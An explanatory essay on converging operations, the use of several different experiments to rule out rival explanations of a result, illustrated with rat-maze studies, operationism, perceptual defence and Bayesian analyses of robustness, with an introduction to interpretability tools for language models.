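# Converging operations: ruling out rival explanations of what an experiment measured, with applications to interpretability

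## Why can one result not show what an experiment measured?

Converging operations are sets of different experiments that together rule out rival explanations of a result. The method comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe processes such as perception and memory and have to infer them from how people and animals behave. Researchers who study the inside of AI models have a similar task, because a measurement of what a model computes often fits several explanations of what the computation is for.

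The physicist Richard Feynman told a well-known story that illustrates the difficulty in *Cargo Cult Science*, his 1974 commencement address at Caltech. He described a rat experiment that he credited to "a man named Young" and dated to 1937. Young had a long corridor with doors along both sides. Rats entered through the doors on one side, and the food was behind a door on the other. He wanted to train them to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in, but they went to the door where the food had been the time before.

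If Young had always let the rats in at the same place, he could not have told whether they were counting doors or recognising one particular door, because either way they would have ended up at the third one. Moving the starting point showed that they recognised the door. Since the corridor looked uniform, Young then had to find out how.

Young first painted the doors to make their surfaces alike. The rats still found the old door, so they did not need a visible difference between the doors. He then used chemicals to change the smell after each run. The rats found the door again, so they did not need the smell of food, provided that the chemicals really masked it. Next he covered the corridor to hide the lights and the layout of the laboratory, and this made no difference either. He finally worked out that the rats were going by the sound of the floor under them, and he set the corridor in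 sand. The rats then stopped recognising the old door and learned to go to the third one.

Feynman added that the rats could tell the doors apart again if Young relaxed any of his conditions. If a rat can use whichever of smell, sight or sound is available, its success without smell shows only that it can manage without smell. It may well have been using smell before. The effect of the sand is also hard to interpret, because sand changes how a floor feels as well as how it sounds.

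### The experiment behind the story

Nobody has found a paper by a Young that matches Feynman's account. The essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* describes an intermittent search of more than ten years. The obvious candidate was Paul Thomas Young, an animal psychologist with a doctorate from Cornell, where Feynman later taught, but his publications contain no such experiment. In 2023 a reader came across a dissertation on "floor cues" by Quin Curtis, who had worked at the University of Michigan under John Shepard, a psychologist who had studied mazes for decades. The essay concludes that "Young" was probably Curtis. Like the experimenter in Feynman's account, Curtis put sand on the floor and varied the starting point. Feynman could have heard of the work at Cornell, where Curtis apparently worked for a time, or at Michigan, which Feynman visited in the late 1940s. The identification is a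 good inference, but no document links Feynman to Curtis or Shepard.

The Michigan experiments were less tidy than Feynman's version. Shepard's maze repeated the same layout of alleys several times. The rat had to turn the same way at every junction except the last, where it had to turn the other way. If the rats had only memorised a sequence of movements, they should have gone wrong when Shepard put them in partway along. They soon reoriented themselves and reversed their turn at the correct junction, so something there must have allowed them to tell it from the others.

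Curtis (1936), in *The Effect of Floor Cues upon the Mastery of the Unit-alike Maze*, lists the tests Shepard used to look for the mark. He raised the walls, moved the maze about the room and ran the rats in darkness. He straightened the wall panels and later shuffled them, wiped the alleys with water after each run, and jacked up the centre of the maze to alter any slopes in the floor. Apart from a few hesitant runs in the dark, the rats carried on as before. Then he swapped two pieces of flooring, one from just before the exceptional junction and one from the matching spot a unit earlier. All the rats seemed confused at the swapped pieces, and many made the exceptional turn one junction too soon. Changes beneath the surface of the floor upset them more than changes to its covering, so Shepard took the cue to be the resonance of their own footfalls.

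Curtis tried to remove this cue. For his 1931 master's thesis, he laid oilcloth over sand, trained rats on a pattern of two units and then started them from other points. They ran the same pattern wherever he put them, and he concluded that the floor gave them no cue. By 1936 he had realized that the floor might still have differed from place to place, and that the rats might have found it easier to remember their own movements. He therefore varied the starting point during training, which made that kind of memory unreliable. On sand under rubber sheeting, the rats made about 81 per cent of their runs without error, whereas he estimated that rats with no local cue could manage only about a third.

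Bare sand made the task harder for the rats, but Curtis found no floor on which learning disappeared. The average was 53 per cent on nine inches of sand and 46 per cent on suspended wire mesh, compared with 87 per cent on concrete (leaving out one rat that never learned). He also could not say what the cue was. The rats did best on the smoothest and hardest floors, which counts against touch. But they did worst on wire mesh, which might have been expected to resonate strongly, and that counts against sound. He suggested making the floor vibrate continuously to distinguish the two, since this ought to interfere with a cue that depends on sound.

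### From a result to a hidden process

In each of these experiments the researcher saw where a rat turned and inferred how it had found its way. That inference depends on assumptions about the apparatus, such as that the doors are alike or that oilcloth over sand is the same everywhere, and the result does not test them. If one of these assumptions is false, the same result can come about in a different way. A rival explanation is one that differs from the researcher's claim but would also account for the result. Curtis claimed in 1931 that his floor offered no cue, and the rival explanation was that it offered a cue the rats did not need to use.

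Many rival explanations involve a confound, a factor that varies with the one under study and could produce the result by itself. *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* includes a case from Nicholas Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford, known only through personal communication. Rats there seemed to find their way through a maze by slight differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats have very poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. Its colour and odour changed together from wall to wall, so the rats could have used either to turn correctly. When the researchers controlled for smell, the rats' apparent colour vision disappeared.

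Controlling for smell was a discriminating test, which is a test whose expected result differs depending on whether the claimed explanation or a rival is true. Running more rats through the same painted maze would not have separated the two explanations, because the rats would have kept succeeding whether they saw the colours or smelled the paint.

A researcher can design such a test only against a rival explanation that somebody has thought of. Curtis describes how the psychologist John Watson, in 1907, blinded some rats, partly deafened others and removed the sense of smell from a third group. All of them could still run the maze, and Watson concluded that rats rely mainly on the sense of their own movements. But when he rotated the whole maze 180 degrees, which left the sequence of turns unchanged, the rats had to relearn it. Watson could not explain this. He had ruled out only the senses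 he thought to test, and the rats were evidently also using some other cue.

The forum post *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* generalises from a similar experience in business. Its author, a data scientist at a start-up, had compared versions of the company's sign-up pages and attributed the differences in sign-ups to content and design, but later found signs in the server logs that some of the biggest effects came from loading delays. For instance, changing the order of two screens could hide a slow page behind an extra one. The author says the figures are invented, so the case is only an illustration. The post argues that people almost never learn what they meant to learn from experiments with a yes-or-no question, because they don't know which confounds matter, and that the remedy is to measure many things at once.

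This seems too strong. Shepard's swap of the floor pieces came close to a yes-or-no experiment, and it was the most informative one he ran. It worked because he had already tried the walls, the lights and the smells, and because the floor-cue explanation predicted a specific mistake at a specific junction. One commenter on the post also pointed out that the more variables a researcher records, the more of them will correlate by chance.

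Feynman advised experimenters to publish the other causes that could explain their results, along with the tests that had eliminated them, so that readers could check the elimination. *An Unexpected Cue in Maze Learning* (Shepard, 1929) reported that "numerous tests" had excluded sight, smell and ordinary touch. But it was a conference abstract of about a page and did not describe the tests, so readers in 1929 could not check them.

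### Language models and the tools for studying them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes an input. Most layers contain attention heads, which are units that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head might carry information about "keys" to the last token, where the model predicts whether "is" or "are" comes next. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

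Training produces these computations by adjusting the network's weights to improve its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Interpretability researchers try to find out what models have learned. They have a great advantage over Shepard because they can record and alter any activation in a model whose weights they hold. They still have to infer what an activation contributes to the model's behaviour, mostly with a handful of tools.

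A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of studies, mainly between 2016 and 2019, that used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. When a probe is accurate on sentences it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property at the layer probed.

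Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network's activations to see how its output changes. For example, a researcher might set the output of one attention head to zero and test the model again. If the model now fails at a task it could do before, researchers usually conclude that the task depends on that head.

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". If patching in an activation from a run on the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris", that activation appears to carry the information that decides the answer. Researchers use ablation and patching to look for circuits, subsets of a network's components that they claim carry out a particular behaviour.

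A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in an activation more or less strongly. Researchers read the passages where a direction is strongest, and if nearly all of them are about bridges, they label it "bridges". They then call the direction a feature, which amounts to claiming that it represents bridges inside the network.

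Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes. If a researcher adds the "bridges" direction and the model starts to mention bridges, researchers usually treat this as evidence that the direction represents bridges and that the model uses it.

Barez and colleagues caution that researchers should consider carefully what they may conclude from the presence of information in a network. Suppose that a probe on a middle layer distinguishes nouns from verbs with 95 per cent accuracy in sentences it was not trained on. The network may compute each word's part of speech, and its later layers may use this to predict the next word. Or the activations may encode only which word the network has just read, and the probe may have learned from its training examples that "table" is a noun and "bring" is a verb. Or most of the nouns in the sentences may come straight after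 "the" or "a", in which case the probe could reach the same score by detecting a trace of the previous word. All of these explanations go beyond the measurement, which is only of the probe's accuracy.

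## What is a converging operation?

A researcher can avoid claiming more than a measurement shows by defining the concept as whatever the measurement yields. "The network represents part of speech" would then mean only that a probe reaches a certain accuracy. There would be no rival explanations to rule out, because the researcher would be claiming nothing about what produced the score. Many psychologists adopted a version of this idea, called operationism, in the 1930s, and converging operations began as an attempt to repair it.

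### Operationism

Operationism goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied materials under high pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and the existing gauges broke down. He had to devise new ones, which gave him good reason to ask what "pressure" meant at levels nobody could yet measure. Einstein's theory of relativity raised a similar question about time. Physicists had called distant events simultaneous without specifying how anyone would check, and Bridgman thought they would have noticed this gap much earlier if they had asked how to check.

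Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, proposed that a concept means nothing more than a set of operations, or procedures. In his view, the concept of length means only the procedure for measuring it, such as laying a measuring rod along a wall repeatedly and counting how many times it fits. An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it.

Astronomers can't lay a rod to the Moon, so they measure its distance by timing a beam of light there and back. Bridgman accepted that this procedure strictly gives a different concept from measuring with a rod, and that the new concept ought to have its own name. He let physicists use the word "length" for both concepts, provided that the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used. But he regarded this agreement as only a practical reason for keeping the name.

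*Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992), a history of operationism in psychology, describes how the idea spread. The philosopher Herbert Feigl came to Harvard in 1930 and brought it to the attention of the psychologists there. By 1935 one of them, S. S. Stevens, was promoting it in psychology journals. It suited behaviourists, who wanted psychology to be about observable behaviour and needed a respectable way to talk about states like hunger. Edwin Boring's remark that "intelligence is what the tests test" is now a stock example of operationism, although he wrote it in 1923, four years before Bridgman's book.

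Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, offered a more detailed example in 1936. He proposed to define a rat's "food-demand" by depriving it of food for a certain number of hours and counting how often it would then cross an electrified grid to eat. He could then plot crossings against hours and look up any rat's food-demand from the time of its last meal. Green argues that the number of crossings depends on how well the rat tolerates shocks as well as on how hungry it is. The definition makes this confound hard even to describe. If food-demand is the number of crossings, a rat that crosses more often because its feet are insensitive has a greater food-demand by definition, and the researcher cannot say that the measure is wrong.

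Green also argues that Tolman reversed Bridgman's idea. Bridgman wanted operations to replace unobservable concepts. Tolman used operations to make such concepts respectable, while still thinking of hunger and purpose as real states that cause behaviour. Green thinks most psychologists have done the same ever since.

### Two or more operations

Converging operations are two or more experimental operations that allow a researcher to select or eliminate alternative hypotheses or concepts that could explain a result. An operation can be a new measure or a change to the stimulus, the instructions or the way people answer. The psychologists Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen gave this definition in their 1956 paper *Operationism and the Concept of Perception*. They regarded perception as a process that intervenes between a stimulus and a response and that nobody can observe directly.

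To eliminate a rival explanation, the operations must differ enough that it can't explain the results of all of them. If Tolman had replaced his electrified grid with an electrified ramp, he would have gained no new information, because a rat that tolerates shocks well would do well on both. He could have learned more by measuring how much bitter food the rat would eat, or how fast it ran down an alley with no current in it. A high tolerance for shocks would not explain why the rat ate more of the bitter food.

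The other part of the definition is about the resulting concept. In a later paper, quoted in Burns (2014), *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, Garner and his colleague Felfoldy wrote that a concept tied to a single operation "is nothing more than a restatement of an experimental result", whereas one that develops from several different operations "achieves a status independent of any one of the operations". If Tolman's hungry rats had crossed the grid more often, eaten more bitter food and run faster, he could have dropped any one of these measures and still had a usable concept of hunger. He could also have recognised a rat with insensitive feet, because its grid score would not have matched its scores on the other two measures.

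Other researchers soon proposed related methods, including the matrix of correlations that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959 and the programme of elimination that John Platt called "strong inference" in 1964.

### Taboo words

Garner, Hake and Eriksen illustrated their method with perceptual defence, the idea, then disputed among psychologists, that the mind shields itself from upsetting material by failing to see it properly. In 1949 Elliott McGinnies had reported that people took longer to recognise taboo words than neutral ones. In experiments of this kind, the researcher flashes a word for a fraction of a second and lengthens the exposure until the person reports the word correctly. If taboo words need longer exposures, perceptual defence is a possible explanation.

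But people might have seen the taboo words just as early and hesitated to say them aloud to a professor. Anyone only fairly sure of having seen an obscenity would probably wait for another flash before saying so. The words may also have been less familiar in print, since publishers in the 1940s rarely printed them, and readers generally take longer to recognise rare words than common ones.

Repeating the experiment with a fresh list of taboo words would not help decide between these explanations. The new words would be just as upsetting, just as embarrassing to say and just as rare in print, so all three explanations predict the same result again. The repetition would still be useful for showing that the result was not due to a peculiarity of the original words.

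Changing the response can show whether people have trouble seeing taboo words or are reluctant to say them. Suppose the researcher teaches people a code before the experiment, in which they say a particular neutral word when they see a taboo one and a taboo word when they see a neutral one. If taboo words are hard to see, people should still do worse when a taboo word is on the screen. If people are reluctant to say taboo words, they should now do worse when a neutral word is on the screen, because they have to respond with a taboo one.

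This does not rule out familiarity, since the taboo words on the screen are still rarer than the neutral ones. To do that, the researcher has to change the stimulus and compare the taboo words with equally unfamiliar neutral words. This comparison is a matched control, which keeps the incidental properties of the test (here, the rarity of the words) and removes the property the claim is about (here, their emotional character). The table shows which words people should do worse on under each explanation.

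| Test | Taboo words are harder to see | People hesitate to say them | People know them less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words, same procedure | Taboo | Taboo | Taboo |
| Coded responses | Taboo | Neutral | Taboo |
| Neutral words of equal rarity | Taboo | Taboo | No difference |

Neither of the last two tests is enough by itself. But if people do worse on taboo words in both, the result with coded responses counts against hesitation as the explanation, and the result with rare words counts against unfamiliarity. Only the perceptual explanation predicts both results.

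In practice, more than one explanation may be partly true. Suppose that difficulty in seeing a taboo word adds a time *p* to the exposure people need, and reluctance to say one adds a time *r*. In the ordinary experiment, taboo words need *p* + *r* more exposure than neutral ones. With coded responses, taboo words on the screen add *p* and neutral ones add *r*, so the difference is *p* − *r*. If the researcher found differences of 30 and 10 milliseconds, *p* would be 20 and *r* would be 10. This calculation assumes that the two delays simply add up and that people are as reluctant to say a taboo word in code as they are to report one they saw, and both assumptions could be wrong. People may also be embarrassed to admit having seen an obscenity, and the code doesn't prevent this if the researcher knows what each response stands for.

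Bootzin and Natsoulas (1965), in *Evidence for Perceptual Defense Uncontaminated by Response Bias*, changed the response in another way. They flashed a word for 0.03 seconds and then asked people to choose it from a pair. The two words were either both anxiety-arousing or both neutral, so a general reluctance to choose anxiety-arousing words could not lead anyone to the wrong answer. People were still less accurate on the anxiety-arousing words.

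This is good evidence that reluctance isn't the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that people failed to see the words because the words upset them, since the two words in an anxiety-arousing pair might simply have been harder to tell apart. The effect also shrank with repeated exposure until it was no longer statistically significant, which could mean that the words had lost their power to upset people or that people had needed practice at recognising unfamiliar words. The experimenters also compared people with extreme scores on personality scales and got unexpected results.

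In the same year, Natsoulas (1965) reviewed the recent experiments in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*. He defined perceptual defence narrowly, as a failure of perception itself caused by the emotional character of the stimulus, and judged the experiments mainly by whether they could eliminate response bias. He then added another rival explanation, the "stimulus-effect hypothesis", which he took from the psychologist Gerald Blum, and concluded that every experiment he discussed still needed converging operations to eliminate it. Under this hypothesis, an emotional word may affect people's answers without making them see less. Someone might see the word perfectly well but be so startled that they pick the wrong answer. Forcing a choice between two upsetting words does not rule this out, because the startling word is still on the screen.

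Sixteen years after McGinnies's report, researchers had a much better idea of which rival explanations they needed to rule out, but they had not ruled out all of them. Critics, including Eriksen, had meanwhile attacked the early studies for relying on what people were willing to say aloud.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, gives one number for how well people can tell two stimuli apart and another for how inclined they are towards one of the answers. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues reject the common practice of reading a change in the first number as perceptual and a change in the second as response bias. For example, if an illusion made every line look a little longer, people would say "long" more often without getting any better or worse at telling lines apart. The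 analysis would record a bias towards answering "long", even though the change was in how the lines looked.

### Integral dimensions

Garner and Felfoldy used converging operations in 1970 to establish a distinction between two ways in which people perceive the properties of an object. People can easily judge the tilt of a parallelogram while ignoring its size, but they find it much harder to judge how vivid a colour is while ignoring how bright it is. Psychologists call size and tilt separable dimensions, and the brightness and vividness of a colour integral ones.

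Burns recounts how the distinction arose from studies of similarity. Researchers asked people how similar various objects were and then looked for the formula that best turned the objects' differences into a single distance. Suppose that two objects differ by *x* on one dimension and by *y* on the other. One candidate, the city-block formula, adds the two differences:

*d* = *x* + *y*

The other is the Euclidean formula for distance in a straight line:

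*d* = √(*x*² + *y*²)

If two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another, the city-block distance between them is 7 and the Euclidean distance is 5. The city-block formula fits people who compare objects on each dimension separately and add up the results. The Euclidean formula gives the same distance when the axes are rotated, so it fits people for whom neither dimension stands out. In 1950 Fred Attneave found that the city-block formula fitted judgements of shapes much better than the Euclidean one. In 1958 Warren Torgerson reported strong support for the Euclidean formula in judgements of coloured chips.

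In 1967 Hyman and Well noticed that the argument had become circular. Researchers said that people followed a different formula for each kind of dimension, but they could tell which kind a dimension was only by seeing which formula fitted. This is what Garner and Felfoldy meant by a concept that only restates a result. Few studies had used the same method for both kinds, and none had used the same people, so the difference could have come from the experiments rather than the dimensions. Hyman and Well therefore tested the same people on both parallelograms and colours, using the same method. The Euclidean formula fitted well only for the colours.

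A year later they put the two properties of a colour on separate patches, so that the left patch varied only in vividness and the right patch only in brightness. People now judged the stimuli the way they judged parallelograms. The test could distinguish between explanations because it changed only whether brightness and vividness belonged to the same patch. If the earlier result had been due to something special about colour, the judgments would not have changed.

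Garner and Felfoldy then added two measures based on how fast people sort objects. For example, people might sort four colours, each either bright or dark and either vivid or dull, by brightness as quickly as they can. In the control task, vividness stays the same throughout. In the redundant task, it varies with brightness, so that every bright colour is vivid and every dark one is dull. In the filtering task, all four colours appear, and people have to ignore vividness. If brightness and vividness are integral, people should be faster in the redundant task than in the control task, because the colours differ more, and slower in the filtering task, because they cannot ignore vividness. If the dimensions are separable, people should be equally fast in all three tasks.

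Each of these results has an obvious rival explanation. People might be faster in the redundant task because they switch to whichever dimension is easier, which they could also do with separable dimensions. But switching would not make them slower in the filtering task, where vividness does not indicate the answer. They might be slower in the filtering task because it has four stimuli and the control task has only two. But then they should also slow down when they sort four parallelograms by tilt, and they do not. Neither explanation applies to the similarity judgements, which do not depend on speed.

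Garner and Felfoldy defined integral dimensions by three results together: similarity judgements that follow the Euclidean formula, faster sorting when the dimensions vary together (the redundant task), and slower sorting when they vary independently (the filtering task). The two sorting measures are less independent of each other than of the similarity judgements, because both compare reaction times with the same control task. An unusually easy control task would hide a gain in the redundant task and exaggerate the slowdown in the filtering task.

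Psychologists who study infants also rely on converging operations, because infants cannot report what they see. Researchers can test whether infants treat two displays differently, for example by timing how long they look. Bertenthal and Longo (2002) point out that, strictly speaking, such a result shows only that infants can tell the displays apart, not which difference they noticed. Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, review experiments on how infants perceive the motions of a body, and recommend testing competing interpretations one after another until only one plausible interpretation remains. They add that knowledge of how adults perceive, and of how the ability develops, can narrow the choice but cannot settle it. Bertenthal and Longo, however, doubt that a series of yes-or-no tests can capture all the interactions behind human behaviour.

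### What do the operations converge on?

Garner, Hake and Eriksen offered their method as an improved form of operationism. In a passage that Burns quotes, they held that a concept's meaning comes entirely from the operations behind it. This leaves them open to an objection that the philosopher L. J. Russell made to Bridgman in 1928. Russell argued that if each operation defines its own concept, then measuring a wall with two different rulers gives two different lengths, and so does using the same ruler on two different days. There would then be no clear reason to care whether the results agree.

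Christopher Green's *Operationism again* turned this objection against converging operations, which the psychologist Randolph Grace had defended in *On the Failure of Operationism* (2001). Green argues that if there is no concept apart from the operations, they have nothing to converge on. They might still agree, but that would mean no more than if a thermometer in someone's mouth and a tape measure round their belly both read 37. Two measurements of a wall should agree because the wall has a length that exists independently of the rulers, which record it more or less accurately.

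Grace's defence was that psychologists had misread Bridgman. Bickhard's *The Tragedy of Operationalism* quotes Grace as saying that Stevens's "real error" was to accept an unobservable construct defined by only one set of operations. Bridgman had wanted evidence from at least two independent sets before he would count something unobservable as real, and he later retreated from his claim that a concept is synonymous with its operations. On this reading, the converging operations of the 1950s corrected Stevens's mistake. Grace went further and called them the only way to make potentially valid inferences about unobservable things.

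This may well be a fair reading of Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes it as highly doubtful that he intended a precise theory of meaning. But this reading does not answer Green, because adding a second operation to a definition does not explain why the two belong together, and anyone who looks for independent evidence that something is real has already assumed that it is more than the evidence. Green replies that Bridgman's retreat to a looser connection between concepts and operations does not help either. Bridgman had wanted concepts so secure that no future Einstein could overturn them, and a looser connection cannot provide that.

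Bickhard argues that operationists confuse the meaning of a claim with the testing of it and with the measurements used in the test. He imagines a theory that one mental task requires an extra processing step compared with another. If the theory is right, people should take longer over that task and perhaps make more errors. A psychologist can measure the delay and the errors, but neither is what "an extra processing step" means. Physicists have similarly tested the theory of quarks in many ways, such as by scattering particles at high energies, without defining quarks as scattering patterns. Bickhard concludes that Grace was wrong about the only valid means of inference, because scientists draw such inferences all the time by testing predictions.

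He seems to be right about meaning, but his own example is a good case of converging operations. If people are slower on one of the tasks, they may have an extra step to complete, or they may be taking more care. More care should reduce errors, whereas an extra step gives them another chance to make one. A psychologist can therefore tell the two explanations apart by measuring errors as well as time, without having to define anything by either measure.

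The method loses very little when it is read as a rule for designing experiments. Green fully agrees with Grace if the claim is only that experimenters should take several different measures of what they cannot directly observe. Eliminating rival explanations requires no theory of meaning, only that the rivals predict different results. A concept can also still be independent of any one operation, though not for the reason Garner and his colleagues gave. It is independent because it refers to a process in the person or animal, and each operation is a fallible sign of that process, much as high blood pressure can be a sign of anger without being anger.

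The two readings differ most clearly when the operations disagree. Suppose that a rat crosses the electrified grid many times but does not eat the bitter food. To a strict operationist, the two procedures define separate concepts, so the different results need no explanation. A researcher who thinks that crossing the grid and eating bitter food are both signs of hunger has to find out whether the rat is insensitive to shocks, especially averse to bitterness, or hungry in some way that the theory did not allow for. Bridgman's caution is still useful here, because two procedures with the same name may measure different things.

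## When does a second experiment count against a rival?

A second experiment counts against a rival explanation when its result was more probable under the claim than under the rival. The likelihood ratio compares the two by dividing the probability of the result if the claim is true by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 8 means the result was eight times as probable under the claim. If the ratio is 1, the result was equally probable under both explanations, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them, even if it is striking.

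Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, connects this ratio to what a researcher should believe:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability of the claim divided by the probability of the rival. If the two were equally probable beforehand and the likelihood ratio is 8, the claim is now eight times as probable as the rival.

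### The painted maze in numbers

In the painted maze at Oxford, rats seemed to see colours but were smelling the paint. Suppose a researcher starts with three explanations of how the rats might find their way, with invented probabilities. The claim, H, is that they see the colours of the walls (0.4). One rival, R1, is that they smell the paint (0.4). The other, R2, is that they remember their own movements (0.2).

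In test A, the researcher lets a group of rats into the painted maze at varying points and sees whether they learn the way to the food. Rats that navigate by the colours or by the smell of the paint would succeed with probability 0.9. Rats that navigate by remembering their movements would succeed with probability only 0.3, because the starting point keeps changing. In test B, the researcher also masks the smell of the paint. The probability of success is then 0.8 for rats that use the colours, 0.1 for those that use the smell and 0.3 for those that remember their movements.

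If test A succeeds, the researcher multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the probability of success under that explanation, which gives 0.36, 0.36 and 0.06. These add up to 0.78, and dividing each by 0.78 gives the new probabilities.

| Results so far | H: colour | R1: smell | R2: movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A succeeds | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| A succeeds twice | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
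| A and B succeed | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| A succeeds, B fails | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |

Repeating test A helps rule out the idea that the rats remember their movements, because each success is three times as probable if they see the colours. But success has a probability of 0.9 whether the rats use colour or smell, so the likelihood ratio between those explanations is 1, and a hundred more successes would leave them at 0.5 each. A single success in test B has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of colour, which would raise its probability from 0.5 to about 0.89.

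The researcher has to accept the opposite result on the same terms. If test B fails, smell becomes more than four times as probable as colour, which is roughly what happened at Oxford.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation treats the list of explanations as complete. Suppose the researcher had reserved a probability of 0.1 for explanations nobody had thought of, and had reduced the other three in proportion. Suppose also that the missing explanation is that the paints differ in texture and the rats feel their way, so that they would succeed in both tests with a probability of 0.9. After the two successes, the probability of the colour explanation would be 0.67 instead of 0.84, and the reserved probability would have risen from 0.10 to 0.21. In practice, researchers can't do this calculation, because they don't know what an explanation they haven't thought of would predict.

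The calculation also assumes that, under each explanation, the result of one test gives no information about the result of the other. This fails if the tests share a source of error. Suppose the same assistant scores both tests and may be counting hesitant runs as correct. A success in test A makes it more likely that the assistant is doing this, which makes a success in test B more likely under every explanation. If the probabilities of success in test B rise from 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, then after a second success the probability of the colour explanation is only 0.60, and that of the smell explanation is 0.33.

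### How do the tests have to differ?

Scientists call a result robust when they obtain it by several different methods. Philosophers have disagreed about which differences between the methods matter. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) argues that the methods must differ in ways that distinguish the claim from rival explanations.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water under his microscope. He first suspected something peculiar to that species, whose grains are unusually large and cylindrical, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He then considered a sexual drive in pollen, and finally a vital force in living matter. He ruled out the vital force by finding the same motion in powdered minerals. Later physicists changed the container, the liquid and the lighting. By 1913 Jean Perrin could conclude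 that the motion came from inside the liquid, as Einstein's molecular theory implied.

On Schupbach's account, tests are diverse if a researcher can put them in an order in which each one discriminates between the claim and some rival that the earlier tests left standing. The claim has to explain a success strongly, and the rival has to explain a failure strongly. He measures how strongly a hypothesis *h* explains a result *e* by

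(P(*h* | *e*) − P(*h* | not *e*)) / (P(*h* | *e*) + P(*h* | not *e*))

where P(*h* | *e*) is the probability of *h* given *e*. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 if the result makes no difference to the hypothesis. In the painted maze, after one success in test A, colour explains a success in test B with a strength of 0.67, and smell explains a failure with a strength of 0.75. If the researcher repeats test A instead, the strength with which smell explains a failure is −0.21, since rats that smell the paint ought to succeed.

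Schupbach's formal conditions require both strengths to be close to 1, so test B only approximates his ideal. If rats that see the colours had been certain to succeed in test B, and rats that need the smell had been certain to fail, the probability that the rats see the colours would have risen to 0.95. Schupbach proves that success in an ideal test always makes the claim more probable. The size of the increase depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it fitted the earlier results. The proof allows for explanations nobody has listed, but these can also become more probable, and one that also made the success certain would do so in the same proportion as the claim.

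The painted-maze calculation assumes that only one explanation is true, but rats might well use both colour and smell. In Schupbach's example of such a case, molecular motion and a vital force could both have been real, but anyone who accepted the vital force would have had little reason to infer molecular motion from moving pollen. The experiment with minerals ruled out the vital force. Ruling out the rival does not always strengthen the claim in such cases, because it also rules out the possibility that both are true, but Schupbach argues that it usually strengthens the claim considerably.

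Earlier accounts required tests to be independent. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed that they should fail independently. If three methods each give a wrong result one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only one time in a thousand. Elisabeth Lloyd proposed that each result should support the claim to the same degree whether or not the researcher already knows the other results.

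Schupbach objects that Brown's experiments were not independent in either sense, yet they eliminated the rivals. The pollen and the minerals were in the same liquid under similar conditions, so a fault in one experiment would probably have affected the other. And once several kinds of pollen had moved, seeing another kind move added less support than it would have by itself.

His account seems better for rivals that researchers can name. It explains why a small change to an apparatus can be worth more than a new one. If physicists suspect that something peculiar to water causes the motion, they can put the particles in alcohol and change nothing else. Independence still helps against faults nobody suspects, because an unrelated method is less likely to share them.

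### When varied evidence confirms less

Many philosophers have held that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. This variety-of-evidence thesis has exceptions.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, imagined instruments that are either perfectly reliable, with probability *r*, or report at random. An instrument of the random kind gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the truth is. When the reports concern the same prediction, two positive ones from separate instruments support the hypothesis more than two from the same instrument only if

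1 − 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 0

Suppose that *a* and *r* are both 0.2, which makes the left-hand side −0.28. Suppose also that the instruments test the hypothesis directly and that its initial probability is 0.5. Two positive reports raise that probability to 0.84 if they come from different instruments, but to 0.88 if they come from the same one. An instrument that reports at random would rarely give two positives in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works. The probability that it is reliable rises from 0.2 to 0.38 after the first report and to 0.76 after the second.

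This result depends on faulty instruments being erratic, but a scale that reads two kilograms too high will usually do so every time. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) replaced the random instruments with systematically biased ones, which always give a positive report or always a negative one. With the numbers above, a second report from the same instrument then leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 0.69, while a second positive report from a different instrument still raises it to 0.84. Claveau again found exceptions when he let instruments be partly independent, but only where they were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable.

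Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, then found exceptions with much more reliable sources. In one example, a source has a 75 per cent chance of being reliable. If it isn't, it is biased towards positive reports in a third of cases and towards negative ones in the rest. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.50 and has two testable consequences, each with a probability of 0.33 if the hypothesis is true and 0.01 if it is false. A positive report on one consequence raises the hypothesis's probability to 0.79. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 0.79 if it concerns the same consequence, but lowers it to 0.67 if it concerns the other one.

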